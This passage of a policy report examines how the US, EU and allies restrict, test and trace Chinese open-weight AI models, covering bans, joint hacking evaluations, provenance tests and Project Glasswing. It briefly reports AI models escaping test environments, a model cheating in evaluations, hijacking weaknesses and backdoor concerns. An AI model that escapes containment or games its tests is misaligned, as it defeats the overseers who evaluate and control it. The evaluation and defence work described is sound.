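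The order was months old when the public notice appeared. Bot Mutiny gives the order's release date as 24 July, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. If the 60 days ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice. In that case, a software supplier that first heard of the order in October would have been too late to ask its government customer to seek an exception.

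The wording seems to cover a local copy of R1, since the weights are a DeepSeek product whoever runs them. But most of DHS's reasons, such as DeepSeek's servers in China and the data it collects from users, apply only to the hosted service. Only the warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to a local copy. It is also unclear whether "DeepSeek implementations" would include a version of Meta's Llama that an American company trained on R1's answers and sold to an agency.

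DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the order, as Johnson notes, so an agency could comply by switching to Qwen. Private firms and individuals can still use DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that it is hard to track in other companies' products. To find it there, an agency would need something like an AI bill of materials, a record of the models in a product.

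In Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, Congress had already banned the Pentagon and its contractors from using certain foreign AI, with case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, testing and counterterrorism, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The ban applies to contractors while they are carrying out defence or intelligence contracts. Law firms describe its scope differently. WilmerHale says it covers any AI system domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Freshfields sees DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, as the main targets, but warns that contractors must also look into the origins and ownership of other AI.

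According to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, and SpaceX, a large defence contractor, has agreed to buy Cursor. SpaceX's lawyers would have to decide whether an American model with a Chinese base counts as Chinese AI under that definition.

Two pending proposals would make the answer clearer. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 lists ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs through further training, distillation, compression or merging (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October 2026, would ban federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted models. Neither had become law when Zhou wrote in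 mid-October.

The Senate's definition would cover renamed copies, but also derivatives that no longer have the original's faults. For example, the Pentagon would probably be barred from using CTGT's model, which was trained on DeepSeek's answers, even though the censorship did not carry over.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would cover a wider range of developers across the federal government. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it in June 2025. Under the bill, a federal council would list AI from foreign adversaries within 60 days, and the government would publish the list within 180 days and keep it up to date. A developer could get its product removed from the list by certifying that no foreign adversary had made it.

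In October 2026, Moolenaar said the No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' AI from federal systems, according to the House Select Committee on China. The text he introduced is weaker. It requires agencies only to "review and consider" excluding listed AI, and it allows exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work. PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act* lists the bill as still with the House Oversight Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

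### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act does not ban Chinese models, but since August 2025 it has set duties for anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began.

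Developers who release weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation, but still owe the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure them against theft or tampering. A common estimate of training computation is

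$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it learned from. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 are 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, a third of the threshold. Kimi K3 is much larger and may well exceed it, but the total depends on how much of the model is active at once and how much text Moonshot used.

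A developer's duties also depend on the model's licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as open if it requires some commercial users to get separate permission. Moonshot would therefore probably have to provide the full documentation for K3, while DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies for the exemption. Developers have the lightest duties for the models that people can pass on most freely, unless those models are very large.

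Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could probably get a download page taken down, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded, and it might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. The Act is more useful for getting information from developers who want European customers.

### The House committees' report

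Two committees of the US House of Representatives opened a joint investigation in April 2026 into models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Over seven months, the committees requested documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and researchers.

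The committees' report of 20 November makes 12 recommendations. The two main restrictions would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Smalley reports. They would go well beyond the DHS order by covering every Chinese developer and reaching private companies such as electricity suppliers. The report also recommends, among other measures, an American open-weight programme, AI bills of materials, a standard for where models come from, and regular testing of Chinese models. The committees also want to share more threat information and make unauthorised distillation more costly.

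These recommendations come from the two committees' Republican chairmen and are not binding. The House Homeland Security Committee also finds that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track and that the United States has no open-weight alternative at a competitive price and performance. A utility that had to comply with the restrictions tomorrow might therefore not know what to remove or have an equally good replacement. The section on lasting rules and work with allies takes up about one of the report's 50 pages.

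### A wider American ban

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and American technology companies objected, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. Analysts expected no action before Trump met Xi Jinping in September. Several outlets reported in August that the administration had left open models out of its voluntary safety reviews, which does not suggest a settled plan to ban them. Zhou reports that the United States had no general commercial ban as of mid-October.

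Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that Washington's most straightforward option would be to make using the models illegal, because removing them from the internet is so difficult. Just Security argues that a rushed ban is bound to fail because it can't recall weights already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that, for the same reason, export controls work only at certain chokepoints.

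How much this objection matters depends on what the ban is for. The South Korean breaches suggest that a ban on use would do almost nothing to protect against hackers. But it could do a good deal to keep Chinese models out of American companies, even if no copies were recalled. Most banks and cloud companies would stop using a model that the law forbade, because they have auditors and lawyers to keep them compliant.

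The same ban would take useful tools from defenders. KrASIA reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain an attack from OpenAI in July 2026, by which time both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had escaped from test environments. Under the ban, Hugging Face would have had to use another tool.

A ban would also face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist publications from abroad. An American researcher who wants to study or republish Moonshot's weights has First Amendment rights, even though Moonshot itself has none in Beijing.

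Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody reads weights the way they might read source code, and that people mainly use weights to make a machine do something. Courts give the government more room to regulate when a law targets what code does. The law must then serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden much more speech than it needs to. The Supreme Court upheld the law on TikTok under this standard in January 2025, mainly because China could have collected data on some 170 million American users.

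That ruling would help the government defend a ban on DeepSeek's app, but it would help much less with a ban on running the models locally, which sends no data to China. The government would have to justify that ban by the models' security flaws or the help they could give attackers, and explain why a narrower rule wouldn't be enough. If it cited the models' political slant, it would be restricting them because of their content, and courts rarely uphold such laws. American courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects model weights.

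### Testing before restricting

Just Security proposes testing the models first, turning the results into standards, and only then restricting particular models, developers or uses. The government would publish its test results for each major Chinese model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would work with American developers to set standards for weaknesses such as hijacking and jailbreaks. The same standards would apply to American and foreign models, open and closed. The essay estimates that $60 million a year would be enough for CAISI's work, including regular tests of Chinese models.

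These standards would be voluntary at first. Cloud companies might adopt them to satisfy customers and auditors, and government contracts could later require them. The institute's rules for protecting sensitive government information also began as guidance and later became a condition of defence contracts.

Binding restrictions would come from a Commerce Department programme that can prohibit foreign information technology. It could stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. The essay gives two precedents. In June 2024, the department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence. In January 2025, it banned a whole category, Chinese and Russian technology for connected cars.

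The US ban on Kaspersky is a good precedent for restricting DeepSeek's hosted service but a poor one for restricting its weights. Antivirus software soon loses its value when a government cuts off its updates, whereas a private copy of R1 keeps working. The US rule on connected cars is a closer precedent for the weights, because a rule for AI could also specify a type of model and a type of use, such as agents that control a power grid.

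The programme could also be vulnerable in court, because it rests largely on an emergency powers law that does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020 partly for this reason. A court might see weights as information too, although hosting them for paying customers looks more like an ordinary commercial service.

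Restricting models by use makes sense, because a model that summarises public documents can do far less harm than one with access to a bank's passwords. But the standards would need careful drafting. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried, although the essay predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting its standards. A strict requirement on jailbreaks could also fail American open-weight models, since anyone can train out their safeguards too. The essay's standards would also measure a model's ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, which would invite a First Amendment challenge that a purely technical standard might avoid.

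### A bank in Prague

Suppose a bank in Prague buys a program that helps its staff check suspicious payments. A company in Texas made it by training one of DeepSeek's models on examples of fraud, and runs it in a data centre in Virginia. The bank's data goes to the United States and none of it reaches China. The remaining risk is that the program has inherited weaknesses from DeepSeek's model. For instance, a message attached to a payment could hijack it.

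American rules on government devices and contractors don't protect the bank. They might even make it a more likely customer for a product that the American government has rejected. The Texan company can't sell the DeepSeek version to American civilian agencies, but it can build them another version on an American model and keep selling the DeepSeek one in Prague.

The Czech warning might apply if the program touches systems that the country's cybersecurity law treats as essential. The warning exempts models that run locally because they never contact DeepSeek. The bank's model never contacts DeepSeek either, but it runs on a supplier's computers in another country, which is hardly local, so the bank's lawyers could argue for or against the exemption. A restriction on consumer apps, such as Italy's, would not apply.

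The EU's rules on banks' digital resilience require the bank to keep a register of its technology suppliers and plan how to leave the critical ones. The bank would therefore know about the Texan company, but the rules do not specifically require the company to name the underlying model. The AI Act is little help because, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model the size of V3, that would be about $10^{24}$ calculations, far more than a fraud program would need.

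If the US Commerce Department banned American firms from hosting Chinese models, the bank could lose its program because of a decision in which the Czech government had no part. If the ban covered only data centres in the United States, the Texan company might instead move the model to a host in Frankfurt, and the program would work as before, with the same weaknesses.

### What common definitions would add

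Allied governments could close many of these gaps without all banning the same things. They would first need to agree on what counts as a Chinese model. The Senate proposal counts a new model trained on a Chinese model's answers, while the EU would normally treat the company that trained it as a developer in its own right. With a shared definition, the Texan company could make one declaration about its product's origins, and officials in Washington, Prague and Canberra could each apply their own rules to it. The company would also find it harder to withdraw a product in one country and sell it unlabelled in another.

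Allied governments would also need common terms for the different ways a model can be run. "DeepSeek products" can mean an app connected to servers in China, model weights hosted in a Frankfurt data centre, or a copy of the weights on an isolated computer. If a rule distinguished between these, governments could block the app together even if they disagreed about the other two.

Any government can keep Chinese models out of its own devices and purchases without help from allies. A restriction on hosting is less effective when one country acts alone, because customers can switch to a host in another country. If allies wanted to keep hosted Chinese models out of electricity networks, for example, protection would largely depend on the country with the loosest rules, unless the others also restricted what their own operators could buy from abroad.

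Allied governments are unlikely to agree on a long list of banned models for now. Pierre Baque, whose company supplies AI design software to manufacturers, told Nikkei Asia that many firms in Europe and the United States run Chinese open-weight models because they don't trust OpenAI or Anthropic with their critical data. Under a ban, these firms would have to replace a private copy with a service run by someone else, and they would complain to their governments. Allies could more easily agree on rules for a few sensitive functions, which would affect fewer of these firms.

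## Testing models jointly and tracing where they are used

A common rule is of little use to a government that doesn't know what a model can do or which products contain it. Allies can share the work of testing, because published weights are the same in every country. Tracing where a model is used is harder, because a company may never disclose which model its product is built on.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

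Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability, without saying who ran which test. AISI's experts had built the simulated network that K3 had to attack in one test. The other test, ExploitBench, came from Carnegie Mellon University. CAISI produced the comparison of American and Chinese models over time.

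ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model gets a known flaw and has to write an exploit for it. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, ExploitBench grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. This partial credit separates models that would all score zero if only complete exploits counted.

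The network test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack that AISI had already used to measure how far open-weight models lag. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Complete exploits | Average step reached in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
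| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |

K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%, but it shows that K3 can complete the attack. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

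K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards, so the table compares the models' skill and does not measure how easily a criminal could get help from each one.

The institutes called the results preliminary. Because of the way K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. CAISI normally combines many tests into one ability score, using a method adapted from the statistics of school examinations. In a simple version, a model with ability $a$ facing a task of difficulty $d$ has

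$$\text{odds of success} = 10^{(a-d)/400}$$

A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about ten times out of eleven if its score were 400 points higher. CAISI had to estimate K3's ability from ExploitBench alone, so K3's score is less certain than those of the other models. ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws also cover only a narrow part of what hackers do. UK AISI planned to retest K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once K3's weights were released.

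The security firm Irregular tested K3 separately. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 again did better than GLM-5.2, which had not solved any challenge in one of the firm's two sets. K3 had no confirmed successes in the harder set. Because Irregular used different tasks, its results make the ranking of the two models more convincing than another run of ExploitBench would have.

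### What Japan's test of GLM-5.3 added

Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on the same 41 tasks on 30 October 2026. Its first result was badly misleading. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The testers checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had sent nothing to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the tasks. All three concerned the model's written reasoning, including whether it could see its earlier reasoning. With the new settings, every task received a grade and its average score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 improved only to 3.37. The institute couldn't tell how much each setting had contributed.

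The news report also gives results from Z.ai and CAISI, and Blanco describes Z.ai's set-up:

| Test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | Set-up | Average out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, original settings | One attempt per task | 0.61 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, revised settings | One attempt per task | 8.34 |
| Z.ai | Claude Code, at maximum reasoning effort | About 8.70 |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts per task | About 9.8 |

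The last three results agree fairly well. CAISI's should be the highest, because a model that solves a task once in five attempts has about a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three tries. Changing the settings made a far larger difference than the real improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

Japan's main contribution was therefore to show how a competent tester can miss an ability entirely. A government that relied on the first run would have thought the new model less dangerous than the old one. The Japanese institute warned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions doesn't mean the model lacks it. If allies are to rely on one another's best test, they need a way to tell which test is best.

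The evaluation, which was conducted outside Washington, also confirmed CAISI's finding. GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels in eight tasks, compared with one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Many governments could afford to repeat the evaluation, since running all 41 tasks cost about $679 and took 74 hours.

But a repeat has the same blind spots as the original. Both used flaws that were already public, so GLM-5.3 may have read about them in training. Both ran V8 on its own, without the other protections that surround it in a real browser. If testers attempt each of $n$ tasks $k$ times, the uncertainty in the average score (its variance) is roughly

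$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ measures how much the tasks differ from one another and $\sigma_r^2$ how much results vary between attempts at the same task. Another institute that runs the same 41 tasks raises $k$, which reduces only the uncertainty due to luck in individual attempts. New tasks raise $n$ and reduce both kinds. Once two institutes agree on ExploitBench, a third would do more good by testing something else.

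The timing of tests also matters. On 2 October, the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for a month.

### The International Network

Governments can already compare test methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain coordinates the network.

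The Network has run three joint exercises. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Members divided the work, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

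The published participant lists for the language and agent exercises include every member except the United States. American officials have been more active in the Network's discussions. CAISI hosted a meeting on automated testing in San Diego in December 2025, and the Network published a list of good practices and open questions based on that meeting in February 2026.

These exercises were meant to improve testing methods. The Network cannot make a developer hand over a model, make a member test one, or restrict a model that does badly. It is also a poor place to share secrets, because its members include Kenya and Singapore, which belong to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO. New Zealand, which is in the Five Eyes, is not a member of the Network, and neither is Taiwan.

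Members also want different things from it. CAISI said in February that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" there. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the US government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Members can probably agree on how to measure hijacking long before they agree on what score should bar a model from use in a power station.

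### From release to verdict

A smaller group of allies could use the Network's methods to test specific models. Suppose Moonshot releases a new model, Kimi K4, and six governments want a shared verdict on it within a month.

The institutes first need the weights. Once these are published, the institutes can easily download them and compare cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents) to check that they all have the same version. Before publication, they depend on the developer or a host, as with K3. The host may then see the test questions, and its filters may change the answers. Results from a hosted version should count as provisional until someone has repeated the main tests on the weights. Smaller institutes may need to borrow machines for this, because K4 could easily be too large for their own.

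The group would then agree on common tests, including the number of attempts, the limit on how much text the model may produce, and the settings that caused Japan's trouble. Somebody should also check the test records for signs that the model failed to submit its work or cheated, as GLM-5.3 did in some of Irregular's tests. Using the same set-up for every model makes their scores comparable, but it may suit some models better than others. The institutes could therefore report both a standard score and the best score any institute achieved. The best score is more relevant to security because attackers can also adjust the settings.

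Common tests also go out of date. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's most difficult simulated network at the first attempt. AISI has made its networks more realistic. According to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, some now have basic defences such as real-time antivirus software, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of these in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The group would need to add harder tests regularly and keep some old ones to track progress.

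Allied governments should divide the tests among their institutes. Otherwise the institutes might all choose to test hacking, because a computer can grade it within minutes, and leave biology to one another. AISI could run the simulated networks. CAISI could arrange comparisons with closed models without safeguards, which its voluntary agreements with American developers should make easier. A Baltic government could test models for political slant in its own language. At least two institutes should run any test that could change a government's decision.

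Governments can't share some test results with every ally. If a test uncovered a backdoor's trigger, intelligence services as well as defenders would be interested in it, and the country that found it might want to keep it secret. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so an American finding like this could end up with another agency, and Japan or the EU might get it late or never. One partial solution is to share the conclusion without the method. A ministry could act on a warning such as "Do not give this model access to email", but it would have to trust a test it can't check.

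The group then has to publish quickly. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and the joint K3 results took a week. Japan's results for GLM-5.3 came about nine weeks after the weights were released. By then, Moonshot had launched K3.1 Pro. A quick, limited test followed by a fuller one seems the best compromise.

Testers also face the most political pressure when they publish. The US body's duties include looking for hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' models and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. It could do both honestly, but critics would still have reason to question its impartiality, as they did after the Commerce Secretary used its DeepSeek results to promote American AI. Another government might prefer to delay a harsh result while it negotiates a trade deal with Beijing. The group could make interference harder by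 fixing the publication date before anyone knows the results and by letting another country's institute rerun a sample of the tests. It should also publish results that favour a Chinese model.

The hardest part is retesting derivatives. K4's results can't be assumed to hold for products built on it, and there would be far too many of those products to test fully. The institutes could develop a short automated test for hijacking, insecure code and political slant, and apply it first to products that governments buy. NIST says CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation during procurement. But a buyer has to know that a product is a derivative before asking for this test.

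### How Kimi disappeared from Composer 2

Cursor presented its coding model Composer 2 as a new model of its own at launch. Its executives later acknowledged that they had built it by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss". Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

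There was no theft, and nothing suggests that customers' code went to China. But a defence contractor that read only the launch materials would not have known to ask whether the Pentagon's restrictions covered Composer 2.

The further training was substantial. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the recipe for Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained the weights on a large collection of code, then ran the model on programming tasks in a simulated version of Cursor's software and reinforced the approaches that worked. The resulting model may behave quite differently from Kimi, but most of its knowledge still comes from Moonshot's training.

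A model can also lose its name in simpler ways. Someone can download Qwen, change the file name and upload it again. Others merge two models or compress one to run on a cheaper machine. Hugging Face has a field for the base model, but it relies largely on uploaders to fill it in. A software company may then buy access to the result from a supplier who doesn't know its history. A hospital that buys the company's finished product may be unable to find out which model it contains, even if nobody in the supply chain has lied.

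### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials lists a product's models and data and records where they came from. It extends the lists of software components that many companies already keep so they can find faulty components quickly. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, both have fields for AI models. CycloneDX also lets a supplier record which earlier components a component was derived from.

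For Composer 2.5, a useful record would look something like this:

| Entry | Why a buyer needs it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | To know whom to ask | Cursor |
| Base model and version | To look up existing tests and legal restrictions | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 |
| Further training | To judge whether old test results still apply | Code, then practice in simulated software |
| Training data | To look for poisoned or restricted material | Undisclosed |
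| Host | To know who receives the data | Fireworks AI had a part in Composer 2 |
| Hash of the weights | To confirm the exact version | Of little use to customers, who don't receive the weights |

The record's accuracy depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. A supplier can also make it outdated within minutes by switching to another model behind the same programming interface. A contract can require the supplier to announce such changes and let the buyer check.

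Cooperation would help most in setting a common format for the records. If Washington, Brussels and Tokyo each demanded a different record, small suppliers might fill in all of them badly. With one format, an institute that found a fault in Kimi K2.5 could name the version, and every buyer could search its own records for it within hours. Suppliers may object that the records reveal trade secrets, but they could protect most of these by disclosing the base model to everyone and the training details only to a government tester.

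### Testing for a model's ancestry

A buyer who doubts the record can compare the product's model with the suspected original, ideally with access to both models' weights. Developers start training from random numbers, so the small internal units of two separately trained models end up in unrelated orders, whereas a derivative usually keeps its parent's order.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester measures how similar two models' weights are, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again, many times over. Shuffling the units together with their connections doesn't change what a model does, so for unrelated models the original order should be nothing special. If $m$ of $T$ shuffled copies are at least as similar as the original, the chance of seeing such a strong match between unrelated models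 is at most

$$p = \frac{m+1}{T+1}$$

If two models are unrelated, there is a one in a thousand chance that their units will match more closely in the original order than in any of 999 shuffled orders. The researchers tried their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone could try to hide a copy by shuffling its units before release, so the researchers also devised a test that matches up the units by their activity, though it lacks the exact error guarantee.

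Most buyers never see a model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another using only their answers. The tester asks both models to continue many short pieces of text and counts how often they choose the same next word. If they agree much more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those the method flagged were derivatives, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derivatives.

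Those figures would be worse in a search where derivatives are rare. Let $b$ be the share of products that are derivatives, $r$ the share of derivatives that the test finds, and $f$ the share of unrelated products that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged products that are really derivatives is then

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose a test flags 85% of derivatives ($r$) and 5% of other products ($f$). If half of the products are derivatives, 94% of the flags are correct. If only one in twenty is a derivative, 47% are correct, and a government that banned every flagged product would mostly be banning products that aren't derivatives.

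The models in those trials had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi. A finished product can also add its own instructions and filters, or send different questions to different models, which makes its answers harder to compare. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the supplier to share its training records or let a government tester compare the weights.

A model's ancestry can also be misleading about where a security risk comes from. DeepSeek trained a Llama model on R1's answers, and that model shares R1's bias towards insecure code, but a comparison of weights would identify its parent as American. A lawyer can use such a comparison to determine whether a rule about derived weights applies, but a hospital has to test the code its software writes to find out whether it is safe.

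## Shared warnings and defence before open models catch up

Tests and records help buyers avoid unsafe products, but they don't protect a hospital from an attacker who has downloaded a capable model. Giving defenders a head start might protect it. Closed models reach each new level of hacking ability first, and open-weight models have recently followed about four to eight months later. Defenders who can use a closed model during those months can look for flaws and repair them before attackers find them with an open-weight one.

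One thorough search of a widely used program can help every country that runs it, so finding flaws is close to a best-shot effort. Installing the fixes is closer to a weakest-link effort, in which shared security depends on whoever does the least. A head start over open models doesn't help where older models are already good enough for attackers, as they were in the South Korean breaches.

### The Five Eyes warning

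On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They advised organisations to:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, and limit access to the rest
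- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive updates
- restrict who can log in to critical systems, and check their identity properly
- rehearse their response to a break-in.

The agencies also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. They admitted that the five actions weren't new. All five help defenders no matter which model an attacker uses, and that probably made the statement easier for five governments to sign.

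The statement named no foreign country, company or model, and did not mention open weights. Readers drew conclusions from it that the agencies may believe but did not write. CyberScoop, in *Intel agencies*, took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be publicly available within the year. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, linked it to China, which he said was months or even weeks from matching American frontier AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the agencies no longer thought governments could keep such abilities from criminals.

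They also wrote little about their own plans. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, reports the Financial Times's complaint that the statement did not make clear what Western governments were doing to make their countries safer. The statement offered no money, deadlines or access to better models, so a small hospital got sound advice but no extra staff to carry it out.

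### Who got access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already begun the largest public attempt to use the head start. On 7 April 2026, it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search for flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, all American. They are the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

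On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) names neither the organisations nor the countries. Among allied governments, Britain had the clearest role because AISI tested Mythos Preview, though testing a model is different from using it to search a government's own systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to get access but was still negotiating the terms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

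Allies without access still benefited when partners repaired shared software such as Windows, because the same fixes work in every country. But those fixes did not protect software that organisations had written for themselves, such as a Polish bank's internal systems.

When it expanded the programme, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. About three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit test.

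### Many flaws, few fixes

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which runs services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

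Partners usually keep their repairs quiet, so outsiders can follow progress only in open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the programs' maintainers | 5,087 |
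| Known to have a published fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws straight to maintainers, so some may be false alarms. About one in eight reported flaws had a known fix.

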